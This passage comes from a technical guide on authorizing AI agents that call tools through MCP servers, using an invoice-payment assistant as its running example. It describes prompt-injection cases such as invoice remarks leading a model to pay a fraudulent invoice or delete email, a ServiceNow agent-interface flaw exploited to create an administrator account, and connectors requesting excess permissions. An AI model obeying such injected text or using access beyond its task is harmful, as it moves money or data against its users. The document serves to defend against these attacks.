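Lyons writes in The Register that Asana's report on the incident gives no details of the coding error, so any more specific explanation is a guess. But Asana fixed the bug in the MCP server's code, and the customers it notified had all used that server. This suggests that the new tool layer failed to enforce a separation between customers that the older product still enforced. A reviewer can check for the same fault by creating two test companies with identical invoice numbers and requesting the same number from each.

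Input validation has to interpret values the same way the direct API does, as well as allow the same values. Maya's model might write an amount as "6.000", the usual German way of writing six thousand. If the tool server reads this as six, the payment passes the check against her 5,000-euro limit. If the server then forwards the original text to a system that reads it as 6,000, that system makes a payment she isn't allowed to make. The tool server should convert the amount once, check the converted number and send that number onward.

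A rate limit on tool calls alone doesn't reliably limit the load on the API. One call to `list_invoices` could cause 200 API requests if the tool server fetches the details of each invoice. If the API allows Maya 100 requests per minute and the tool server keeps a separate count of 100, she can make 200 by using both routes. Strict parity requires one counter for her requests by every route. If the tool server uses a shared service account, a single busy employee can also use up everyone's allowance.

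Business rules are the hardest to match because they may not be in the API. Suppose the web page disables the "pay" button until the warehouse has confirmed delivery, but the API would accept the payment anyway. The assistant can then pay for goods that never arrived. A direct API request would also have succeeded, so the checks are technically equal, but the assistant has bypassed a rule that every employee follows. The company should move the rule into the API so that it applies to the assistant and any other program that sends requests there.

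Rules that require two different people depend on correct user identity. If the employee who enters an invoice may not also pay it, the API has to compare that employee with the payer. Under a shared service account, the payer is always the account, so the comparison never finds a match. With delegation, the API should compare the person who entered the invoice with Maya, not `invoice-assistant`. Otherwise, she could get around the rule by asking her assistant to pay.

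### Tools that combine several requests

Developers often combine several API endpoints (the addresses where an API accepts requests) into one tool so that the model needs fewer calls. A tool called `supplier_overview` might return a supplier's contact details, open invoices and payment history. Maya is allowed to see every supplier's contact details but only the invoices for her region. If the tool server checks her access to the supplier and then fetches the rest under its own account, that one check authorizes all three requests. The server should make each request as Maya and leave out whatever the API refuses.

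Totals can leak data even if the tool never returns a forbidden record. Suppose the tool reports that the company owes a supplier 80,000 euros across all regions, and Maya can see that the North region owes 30,000. If there are only two regions, she knows that the South region owes 50,000. The tool should calculate the total from the invoices she is allowed to read and label it as the total for those invoices.

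A combined tool that changes data can also stop halfway. If it is paying five invoices and the API rejects the fourth, three payments have already gone out. Each of them was allowed, so parity isn't broken, but Maya may not want an incomplete batch. The tool server can request all five authorization decisions before it starts. The API still has to check each payment when it happens, because an invoice or a permission may have changed since then.

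### Direct database access

A tool that queries the database directly bypasses every check in the API. A read-only connection prevents changes but doesn't stop the tool from reading the South region's invoices. The risk is greatest when the model writes the query, because a developer can't review the query in advance.

The company can restore part of the lost protection by enforcing Maya's limits in the database service. AWS shows how to do this with its DynamoDB database:

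1. The agent's own account has no access to the table.
2. The agent sends the user's signed identity token to AWS's credential service.
3. The service verifies the token and returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry the user's department as a tag. The department comes from the signed token, so neither the model nor the agent's code can choose another one.
4. The agent queries the table with these credentials.
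5. A rule on the credentials allows access only to records filed under that department. The database service refuses any other query instead of running it and filtering the results.

AWS notes that the same pattern works for regions. If the company filed its invoices by region and an injected instruction made the model query South-region invoices, the database service would refuse the query. But the pattern covers only the one rule the company has written into it. The new rule about law firms, the hidden fraud score and any check on the invoice's status would each need a separate solution. It is therefore better to add a missing endpoint to the API.

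### Search indexes and caches

Some questions require a search. If Maya asks which supplier charged for crane hire last spring, the assistant needs an index of the text of all invoices. The program that builds this index has to read invoices from every region, so the index contains text that most users are not allowed to see.

The department filter in AWS's document search relies on a label in a small file next to each document, and that label can go out of date. If the company moves a supplier from the North to the South region, Maya can still find its invoices until someone updates the index. The filter should also run before the search selects its best matches. If the search selects ten invoices and the filter then removes eight, Maya sees only two and may miss better ones from her own region.

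A safer design uses the index only to find invoices and the API to read them. The index returns invoice numbers to the tool server, which requests each invoice from the API with Maya's token and discards any that the API refuses. The model never sees the discarded numbers or how many there were. Each search needs up to ten extra requests, but a mistake in the labels can no longer reveal an invoice. This design doesn't help with summaries that another program has written from several regions' invoices, because nobody can reliably separate the facts in them by region.

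A cache creates the same problem on a smaller scale. To reduce the load on the API, the tool server keeps each invoice for ten minutes. Olivia reads N-2071 at 9:00, and Maya asks for it at 9:02:

```python
# Wrong: Maya receives the copy that Olivia's request created
key = invoice_id

# Better: each user has separate copies
key = (company_id, user_id, invoice_id)
```

Separate copies stop Maya from receiving Olivia's results, but Maya could still read her copy of an invoice for up to ten minutes after losing the right to see it. If that is too long, the tool server can keep the invoice but request a new authorization decision each time. Even then, sharing one copy between users is risky because Olivia may be allowed to see fields, such as the fraud score, that Maya may not see.

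### State handles

The identifier of an unfinished batch is a state handle, a value that the tool server issues so that a later call can continue earlier work. Besides the ownership check described earlier, the Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends random handles and notes that an expiry date reduces the risk further. Randomness and expiry only supplement the ownership check, because a handle passes through the model's context and can end up in a chat, a log or an email.

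The ownership check establishes whose batch it is, but the owner's permissions can change before the batch runs. If Maya prepares ten payments on Monday and moves to another department on Tuesday, the batch is still hers on Wednesday, but she may no longer be allowed to pay those invoices. The tool server therefore has to send each payment through the API when it executes the batch, so that the API checks her current permissions. If colleagues need to work on a batch together, the server should keep a list of its members instead of accepting the handle from anyone who has it.

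Page markers and file links are two other kinds of handle that are easy to overlook. When `list_invoices` returns the first 50 results, it may include a marker for requesting the next 50. If the marker refers to a stored list of everything Olivia may see, Maya must not be able to use it. A tool might return a link to a scanned invoice that opens without signing in. The API would check Maya's rights each time she requested the scan, but anyone with the link can open it until it expires.

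### Why hiding a tool is not a check

If the company left `update_bank_details` out of the list of tools that the host sends to the model when Maya is signed in, the model would rarely propose a change of bank details. But a remark on an invoice could contain the tool's name and arguments, and the model could copy them into a call. If the host forwards any call the model writes, the tool server will run it. Another program could also send the call directly to the tool server.

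A flaw in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle internal support requests, shows that limiting where an agent appears gives little protection. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, describes how someone who hadn't signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10.

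AppOmni, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, traces it to an interface that let outside chat programs pass messages to ServiceNow. The interface accepted a secret that was the same for every customer and identified the user by email address alone. An attacker who knew an administrator's address could skip the sign-in page and the second authentication factor. ServiceNow had a separate interface for outside agents that required an account, but both interfaces sent requests to the same internal queue, so the attacker could reach the agents through the weaker one.

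According to AppOmni, any active agent could run outside testing if the user had the necessary permissions, although people generally believed that it first had to be deployed to a suitable channel. In a demonstration, AppOmni created a new administrator account using an example agent supplied by ServiceNow that could create records in any table. The permission checks may all have worked correctly, since an administrator is allowed to create accounts, but they were applied to the wrong person because the agent route required less proof of identity than the ordinary sign-in.

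ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, and removed the example agent. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of exploitation before the fix. AppOmni recommends requiring a second authentication factor to link accounts and removing unused agents.

Removing a tool prevents anyone from calling it. Hiding one is still worthwhile because it prevents some mistakes and simplifies the model's choice. For Maya, the host should also refuse any call to a tool that wasn't on her list, the tool server should check each call against her permissions, and the API should refuse her requests to change bank details, whichever program sends them.

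### How often tool servers fail to check the caller

The largest measurement so far concerns a basic requirement for parity, that the tool server knows whose authorization it is using. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined the code of 6,137 public MCP servers. They classified 2,846 of them, or 46.4 percent, as insecure because authorization was missing, cached or reused. They describe three patterns:

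- The server makes no authorization checks and trusts every call.
- The server obtains authorization once, stores it, and uses it for all later calls, whoever sends them.
- The server ties authorization to the caller and requires it again when a different caller appears.

Under the second pattern, if Olivia connected the invoice tool server to the accounting system at 9:00, Maya's call for N-2071 at 9:05 would succeed with Olivia's authorization, even though nobody had stolen a credential. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in servers for the chat service Slack, where anyone able to call the tools could read and post messages under the account someone had set up at the start.

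Their program, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages:

1. It finds the places in the code where an incoming tool call starts to run. This is difficult because developers register tools in many ways, and the program recognizes seven of them.
2. It follows the code from each of these places to sensitive operations, such as running a command, writing a file or sending a network request, and looks for an authorization check along the way.
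3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the server in a local test environment and observes whether a call succeeds under the existing authorization.

The study divides insecure servers into classes that differ slightly from the patterns. Adding up its figures by category gives these totals:

| Class | Servers | Share of the 5,400 servers in the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
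| Secure: authorization enforced on each call | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| No authorization checks | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks at run time that rely on stored state or apply inconsistently | 1,639 | 30.4% |

The insecure classes overlap, so they add up to more than 2,846. The breakdown also covers only about 5,400 of the 6,137 servers. The insecure share of those is 52.7 percent, so the headline figure depends on how one counts the 737 missing servers. The abstract's claim that most servers rely on persistent authorization is harder to defend, since the two classes that involve stored or partial checks contain at most 1,881 servers. The largest class is also the vaguest, because it combines servers that reuse another caller's authorization with servers that check only some tools.

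Huang and colleagues checked the program's results by hand on a random sample of 100 projects, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript. The program found 94 percent of the Python tools and all of the JavaScript and TypeScript tools. It detected 92.3 percent of authorization cases in Python and 90.1 percent in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates below 5 percent. If the missed cases were genuine checks, the program counted some secure servers as insecure, but these error rates are too small to explain a result near one half.

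The number of insecure servers that an attacker could exploit is less clear. Huang and colleagues, whose paper is a preprint, did not test any deployed systems. They assume an attacker who can send calls over a network to a server that a legitimate user has already authorized. But the program also handles servers that run as a local process on one person's computer, where a missing check matters much less because there may be no second caller. Most of the projects are also obscure, and 85 percent had 50 or fewer stars, which GitHub users give to show approval.

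Popular projects did no better. Only 23 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars counted as secure. Huang and colleagues separately analyzed 87 widely used MCP-related projects and found that eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. That share is smaller, but the evidence is stronger because two of the eight already had entries in the public vulnerability catalog for similar problems and a third had recently been fixed.

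The study doesn't measure whether tool calls get the same checks as direct API calls. A server in the secure class identifies the caller, but it could still return N-2071 to Maya if it never compares the invoice's region with hers. Conversely, a server without any checks of its own might pass each user's credential to an API that performs all the checks.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the servers' developers rather than a flaw in the MCP specification. They recommend that a server create a separate session for each caller when a connection begins and check every later call against it. Their sample code compares a stored name with one passed in at the start of the connection, but it doesn't prove that the caller is entitled to that name. The current version of MCP also has no protocol-level sessions, so a server can't depend on a check made when the connection began. Maya's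 tool server should instead verify the token that arrives with each call and use the token's identity for every request the call causes.

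## Limit the agent to the task it was given

Equal authorization checks don't stop Maya's assistant from paying a bogus 4,900-euro invoice she never asked it to pay, because she has the right to make that payment. Suppose Maya asks about invoice N-1042, for 1,840 euros, and its remarks tell the reader to settle N-1077 as well. N-1077 is the bogus invoice, which a fraudster submitted under the name of a newly registered supplier. If the model follows the remarks, the company pays the wrong supplier.

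### The full condition for allowing a call

A call should go ahead only if the user may make it, the agent may make it, and the task grant covers it. The task grant is the part of Maya's authority that the assistant receives for one task, here to check one invoice and pay it. For user *u*, agent *g*, task *t*, operation *o*, object *x* and arguments *a*:

allow(*u*, *g*, *t*, *o*, *x*, *a*) ⇔ api(*u*, *o*, *x*, *a*) ∧ agent(*g*, *o*, *x*, *a*) ∧ grant(*t*, *o*, *x*, *a*)

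The term api(*u*, *o*, *x*, *a*) is the API's decision about a direct request from Maya, so any system that meets this condition also has parity.

| Proposed call | May Maya do it? | May the assistant do it? | Does the grant cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay N-1042 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay N-1077 because of the remarks | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Cancel N-1042 after Maya asks for it | Yes | No, the company reserves cancellations for people | Yes | Refused |
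| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes, for some of her colleagues | No | Refused |

*Overlaying Governance* similarly requires the system to check every action against the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment, in addition to the organization's existing access rules.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of frameworks for building agents, found that they control by default which tools an agent can use but don't authorize each call. With such a framework, an assistant that has `pay_invoice` can pay any invoice the API will accept.

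### Start with few scopes and add more on request

The scopes in the access token set the outer limits of a task grant. MCP's security guidance recommends starting with a minimal set that contains only low-risk operations, as WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* quotes it. The host adds the rest through step-up authorization. For Maya's request, it works like this:

1. The host obtains a token with the scope `invoices:read`, and the assistant reads N-1042.
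2. The model writes a call to `pay_invoice`. The tool server returns status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the missing scope, `payments:create`.
3. The host requests a new token with both scopes.
4. The host repeats the call with the new token.

WunderGraph, which sells API software, ran into an endless loop because its host didn't keep earlier scopes. If Maya's host requested only `payments:create`, the new token wouldn't let it read invoices. The next read would fail, the host would request `invoices:read` alone, and the next payment would fail. Hosts can avoid this loop by following the July revision's advice to keep earlier scopes.

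But a host that follows this advice still holds `payments:create` after paying the invoice. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over an agent's lifetime. The simplest remedy is to discard the token when the task ends and start the next task with `invoices:read`.

Step-up authorization also lets injected text trigger a request for more authority. If the remarks lead the model to call `update_bank_details`, the tool server might respond that the scope `suppliers:write` is missing. Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat the scopes in such a response as authoritative for the current request, but this establishes only what the call needs, not whether Maya's task needs the call. The host should therefore decide at the start of a task which scopes it may request. For an invoice payment, those scopes include `payments:create`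 but not `suppliers:write`.

### Put the amount and the payee in the grant

A token with `payments:create` lets the assistant pay N-1077 as easily as N-1042. The `authorization_details` field that limited the sub-agent `scan-reader` to one invoice can limit a payment too. Its standard is RFC 9396. For Maya's payment, the field could contain:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice",
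    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "N-1042"
  },
  {
    "type": "payment",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "identifier": "N-1042",
    "payee": "supplier-317",
    "max_amount_eur": 1840,
    "max_uses": 1
  }
]
```

The standard defines `type`, `actions` and `identifier`. The company has to define the two types and the other three fields, and its sign-in service and API must both support them. The API can then reject a payment for N-1077 even if the call bypassed the host.

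Maya's request names the invoice but not the amount or the payee. If the model took these from the invoice, injected text could change them. The host should instead use ordinary code to look them up in the purchase order and the supplier register, which suppliers can't edit. If N-1042 has no purchase order, the host has no independent source for the amount and should ask Maya.

A grant can limit more than the arguments. Surapani and colleagues describe five levels of least privilege for agents, which for this payment could look like this:

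| Level | Limit for Maya's payment |
|---|---|
| Tools | Only `get_invoice` and `pay_invoice` are available |
| Current step | The assistant can pay only after it has read the invoice |
| Arguments | Invoice N-1042, supplier 317, at most 1,840 euros |
| Returned data | The model receives the amount, due date and order number, but no internal fields |
| Sub-agents | A sub-agent can read N-1042 but can't pay it |

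### Limit counts and totals

Using a token doesn't change it, so the API must record each use to enforce `max_uses`. It also has to recognize retries. If the connection fails after the tool server calls `pay_invoice`, the tool server can't tell whether the payment went through. If it did, the API should answer a retry with the original result instead of paying again.

A grant to pay a batch of invoices should list each one. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to pay everything due to supplier 317 this week. If the grant covers "all invoices due this week", the supplier can submit another invoice while the assistant is working, and the grant will cover that one too. The host should look up the invoices when Maya makes the request and record their numbers, their total and an expiry time in the grant.

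Limits on totals can also fail when several agents work at once. If 2,000 euros remain and two sub-agents each propose a payment of 1,500, both calls pass when the system checks them before recording either payment. *Bounded Agents* uses session budgets to reject forbidden combinations of actions, but Zhou and Zhang point out that its guarantee assumes the system decides on one call at a time. The API should therefore check the limit and reserve the amount in a single step.

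### Who should write the limits

The invoice grant was easy to write because Maya's request was specific and the company had a purchase order. For other tasks, someone has to decide what the request requires.

| Who writes the limits | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They can review and test the limits before anyone uses the agent | They don't know the user's task, so the limits must allow for every task |
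| The user | Maya knows what she wants | She has to express it precisely, and may allow too much to save time |
| A model, from the request | Each task gets its own limits without extra work | The model can misunderstand the request or follow injected text |

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let each user have their own permissions. Twelve reduce the work of writing rules, often by accepting ordinary language or predicting the rules from the task. Eleven use formally defined rules, and twelve enforce rules deterministically. No system fully does all three, because rules that take little effort to write are often hard to check exactly.

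If a model writes the limits, it should do so before it reads anything an outsider could have written. *Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, describes a system in which a model predicts what a task needs before it sees any files or tool results. The host turns this prediction into a limit on the agent's authority for the whole task, and the agent can pass part of that authority to sub-agents.

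The prediction can be wrong even when it is based only on trusted text. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, which derives limits from parts of the user's request, and warn that dividing the request into parts can be ambiguous. "Sort out the invoices from supplier 317" could mean paying them, disputing them or putting them in order.

These methods work best together. Maya's company can set limits that apply to every task, such as the maximum payment the assistant can make, and let a model propose narrower limits for each request. Ordinary code can then check that the proposed limits stay within the company's.

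### Progent: a model proposes rules and a solver compares them

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use this combination. Progent runs between an agent and its tools and checks every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. With Maya's assistant, it would work as follows:

1. A model reads Maya's request and the list of tools, but no invoices. It writes rules that allow `get_invoice` and `pay_invoice` for N-1042.
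2. Ordinary code checks each call. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a call, a model decides whether the rules may need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so injected text in the result can't influence this decision.
4. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
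5. A solver, a program that can prove statements about all possible argument values, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't.
6. If they allow nothing new, Progent applies them. Otherwise the change needs approval.

Progent applies new rules automatically only when the current rules already allow every call that the new ones would allow. The model could lower the maximum amount to 1,840 euros without approval. If the remarks led it to add N-1077, the solver would detect the new permission.

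Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with injected instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, running the agent and writing the rules, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent.

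In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the rules, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore didn't stop any attacks, and the low attack success rates show that the model usually wrote suitable rules. The initial rules alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so this review would interrupt the user far less often than a prompt for every call.

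*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because injected text in tool results may loosen its rules. This can happen if a company approves looser rules automatically, but it can't happen silently if a person decides or Progent refuses them all. However, refusing them all may block tools the user's task needs. For example, if Maya asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from her manager, her request doesn't show which tools those tasks require.

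AgentDojo barely tested whether Progent stops an agent from reading more than it needs, because the rules allowed non-sensitive read-only tools for every task. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

### MiniScope: find the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the scopes that services already offer. MiniScope selects permissions in five steps:

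1. It reads each service's documentation to find out which operations each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope treats it as the broader of the two.
2. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it wants to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. By default, a scope's cost is the number of operations it allows.
4. MiniScope asks the user for any scopes the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
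5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes before forwarding it.

Suppose the assistant plans to read and pay N-1042, and the API offers three scopes:

| Scope | Operations it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices:read` | `list_invoices`, `get_invoice` | 2 |
| `payments:create` | `pay_invoice` | 1 |
| `invoices:manage` | All four operations | 4 |

`invoices:read` and `payments:create` together cost 3, so MiniScope chooses them over `invoices:manage`. This keeps `update_bank_details` out of reach.

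The lowest-cost set isn't necessarily the safest, because a scope with one operation that moves money is more dangerous than one with ten that read public data. MiniScope lets developers replace the cost formula, so a company could assign high costs to sensitive operations. There may also be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether MiniScope's solution is unique. For example, one scope might let the assistant read invoices and contracts, and another invoices and payment history. Either would cover a task that only reads invoices, and neither is narrower than the other.

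Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-written requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the running time. When commercial models from 2025 chose the scopes instead, they matched MiniScope's solution in 70 to 83 percent of cases, but this comparison assumes that MiniScope's own scoring formula gives the correct answer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

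Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for other services with those their advertised functions needed, and found six cases where the products requested more than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although its interface described it as read-only.

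MiniScope wouldn't reliably stop the payment for N-1077. If Maya has granted `payments:create` for the session, that scope also covers a payment to another supplier. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only change a call's arguments. They chose broad permissions because asking users about each invoice or recipient could lead them to approve everything without reading.

The solver also takes the agent's plan as given. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest permission that covers it, so the deletion goes ahead unless the user refuses.

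### AC4A: grant access to particular resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to resources rather than tools. An application's developers arrange its resources in a tree, for example with regions at the top, then suppliers, then invoices. A permission combines a place in this tree with an action such as "read" or "pay". Maya could give her assistant these two:

- read: region North, supplier 317, all invoices
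- pay: region North, supplier 317, invoice N-1042

When the assistant tries to pay N-1077, AC4A makes this check:

1. A function written by the application's developers converts the call into the permission it needs. Here that is to pay invoice N-1077 from supplier 902 in the North region.
2. AC4A selects the assistant's existing permissions for the action "pay".
3. It subtracts what each of them covers from what the call needs.
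4. The permission for N-1042 covers none of it, so AC4A refuses the call and shows Maya what is missing.

The same permissions apply if the agent uses a browser. AC4A hides the parts of a web page that the agent isn't allowed to see or use. But elements that nobody has mapped to a resource stay visible, and the mapping can stop working when the website changes.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. In the booking, an agent with permission to read the June calendar couldn't read July or add an event in June. It needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered these refusals deliberately and didn't measure how well AC4A resists attacks or how many ordinary tasks it obstructs.

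AC4A relies on the developers' function to identify what each call accesses. If the function reports only January's calendar for a call that also reads part of February, AC4A will allow the call. Michael and Roesner don't count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic, because the function could use a model.

AC4A can't yet express a condition such as "less than 200 dollars", so the 1,840-euro limit would need a separate mechanism. Permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one calendar event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that day. Sharma and Grossman suggest single-use permissions as a possible solution.

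| | Progent | MiniScope | AC4A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a permission covers | A tool with particular arguments | A service's scope | A resource and an action |
| Who sets it | A model or a person | A solver, with the user's approval | Usually the user, with help from a model if she wants it |
| Main evidence | Attack benchmarks | Model-written requests and a review of real connectors | Two case studies |
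| Payment for N-1077 | Blocked if the rules name the invoice | Allowed if the scope is already granted | Blocked if the permission names the invoice |

For Maya's company, argument rules like Progent's are the best fit for payments, because they can limit the invoice, payee and amount together. MiniScope's method is more useful for deciding which scopes the token should contain.

### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

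A precise grant can still allow a harmful combination of calls. Suppose the company gives the assistant a tool for sending email, and Maya asks, "Compare supplier 317's prices with its competitors' and ask it for a discount." The assistant needs to read the competitors' invoices and write to supplier 317, so the grant has to cover both. If the assistant attaches a table of the competitors' prices to the email, the grant allows each call, but the company has disclosed confidential information.

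The system has to check where the file's contents came from, because checks on the email's recipient and the file's name would both pass. Supplier 317 is the right recipient, and the assistant is allowed to use the file, which it created a moment earlier.

One solution is to check each call against the calls before it. Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that do this. SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of the agent's interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass between calls. A simple rule could block email to any supplier once the assistant has read a competitor's invoices. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block a discount request that contains no prices. The rule also fails if the assistant can read invoices or send email in a way that the monitor doesn't track.

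### How CaMeL and FIDES track data

CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, track the data instead. CaMeL uses separate models for planning and for reading untrusted data. For Maya's discount request, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees only Maya's request and writes the plan: read the invoices, compare the prices, draft an email and send it to supplier 317.
2. Another model reads the invoices and returns the prices. It can't add steps to the plan.
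3. The program that runs the plan records the source of each value. A draft that contains a competitor's prices keeps a record of where they came from.
4. Before sending the email, the program checks whether supplier 317 may receive data from those sources, and refuses if not.

This design also stops the payment for N-1077, because the plan for Maya's original request contains only one payment, for N-1042, and the remarks can't add another.

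FIDES attaches two labels to all the data it processes. A confidentiality label limits who may receive the data, and an integrity label shows whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the stricter restrictions, so a table with competitors' prices can't go to supplier 317. A rule can also forbid payments that depend on untrusted text. FIDES can keep such text in a variable that the model doesn't see, or let the model inspect it when the task requires that.

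Both systems have practical drawbacks. Shi and colleagues write that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces its usefulness, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance. Michael and Roesner find that designs with separate models are hard to keep flexible while a task is running. For example, the instructions in the email from Maya's manager determine the remaining steps, so a plan written from her request alone can't include them. If the system lets the email change the plan, it has to check whether the manager really wrote it.

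Labels can also block legitimate work. If the assistant reads every supplier's invoices and then writes to supplier 317, a cautious system may treat the whole email as confidential, even when it contains only a greeting and a request for a discount. Someone then has to approve an exception, or the task fails.

Researchers have since tried to make these systems easier to adjust. According to Michael and Roesner, CaMeL and FIDES build their security policies into the design, so the same rules apply to every user. PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES, lets users override its default policies for each request. It also gives the planner the policies and labels, so the agent can choose a plan that needs fewer approvals. For example, Maya's assistant could draft the discount request before it opens the competitors' invoices. Another system, GAAP, analyzes how data moves through the code an agent writes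 for its task, and applies the user's earlier decisions to later requests. Michael and Roesner found no comparable extension of CaMeL for individual users.

Maya's company can apply part of this idea without adopting a research system. It can split the discount request into two tasks, one that reads the competitors' invoices and reports to Maya, and another that writes to supplier 317 without access to those invoices or the report. Maya then decides what to pass from the first task to the second.

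Neither a precise grant nor data tracking can establish that invoice N-1042 should be paid. Maya asked the assistant to pay it if it was correct. If the remarks contain a false claim that the warehouse has confirmed delivery and the model accepts it, the resulting call still has the right invoice, payee and amount. The company can make the API require a delivery record, or have a person check the invoice before it is paid.

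## Require confirmation for sensitive actions

Banks and websites asked people to confirm individual actions long before agents existed. Maya's company can build on three of their methods: re-authentication, step-up authentication, and approvals tied to a payment's amount and payee.

### What the established methods protect against

Many websites ask a user to sign in again before she changes her password or delivery address. This re-authentication stops someone who has found her computer unlocked or stolen her session cookie. It shows that the user is present, but it doesn't tie her sign-in to any particular change.

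RFC 9470, an OAuth standard from 2023, defines step-up authentication, which lets an API request a new sign-in. If Maya's last sign-in is too old or too weak for a payment, the API returns status code 401 with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can also specify how recent or how strong the sign-in must be. The host sends Maya back to the sign-in service and receives a new token that records when and how she signed in. Step-up authorization, by contrast, adds scopes to a token and may not require a new sign-in.

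A fresh sign-in makes a stolen or long-lived token less useful, but it offers little protection against a manipulated model. If Maya signs in again to pay N-1042, the assistant could use the new token a minute later to pay the bogus invoice N-1077.

Under the technical standards for the EU's second Payment Services Directive, the bank must show the payer the amount and payee of an online payment and create an authentication code that works only for that amount and payee. This requirement, called dynamic linking, protects against malware that shows the payer one payment and submits another. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the payees.

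A manipulated model is between Maya and the API, so it can do the same thing as that malware. Dynamic linking is therefore the best of the three methods to copy. The company shouldn't leave this check to its bank, since the rules allow exemptions for dedicated corporate payment systems.

### Choose the actions that need confirmation

Since people may stop reading requests if they get too many, the company should ask only where a wrong call could do serious harm. Five questions help to identify those calls:

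| Question | Ask for confirmation if |
|---|---|
| Can the company undo the action? | It can't, or it would need an outsider's cooperation |
| Does the action move money? | The amount exceeds a limit the company has set |
| Does it disclose data to outsiders? | The recipient would learn something new and confidential |
| Does it change permissions? | It gives someone access or changes a record that later checks rely on |
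| How many records does it affect? | It affects more than an employee would normally change at once |

One positive answer should be enough to require confirmation. If the company added up points instead, permanently deleting a single file could score too low. The payment limit should also apply to the day's total, or the assistant could stay below it by making many small payments.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses a similar scheme. It sorts actions by consequences that people without technical training can recognize: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. It also separates what a tool does from how sensitive its data is. For example, reading a bank record changes nothing but involves sensitive data.

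For the invoice assistant, the questions give these results:

| Tool | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | Could return a large number of records | No confirmation, but a limit on the number of results |
| `get_invoice` | Brings untrusted text to the model | No confirmation, because asking Maya wouldn't remove the text |
| `pay_invoice` | Moves money that the company may not recover | Maya confirms each payment or a list of payments |
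| `update_bank_details` | Redirects every later payment to a supplier | Refused for Maya; a second person confirms it for colleagues who maintain supplier records |

Maya can't approve a change of bank details, because confirming an action doesn't give her a right she lacks. When a colleague requests such a change, the second person should call the supplier on a phone number already in the register, since the number on the invoice may belong to a fraudster. For small payments, the company can decide that a precise task grant makes separate confirmation unnecessary.

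A person can sort four tools by hand, but a company with hundreds may want a model to propose categories. Yan tested this on 100 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model classified each tool from its name, description and input schema. Its main action type matched the human reviewers' choice for 90 percent of the tools, but its full set of action labels matched theirs for only 69 percent. The input also didn't include the arguments of individual calls, so the model couldn't distinguish a payment of 5 euros from one of 5,000. Its proposals are useful as a first draft. Yan's software sensibly defaults to asking the user when a rule is missing or the model's confidence in its classification is low.

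### Why a tool's own label is only a hint

Hosts mostly use the labels that tool servers give their own tools to decide when to ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol lists four that describe behavior:

| Label | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
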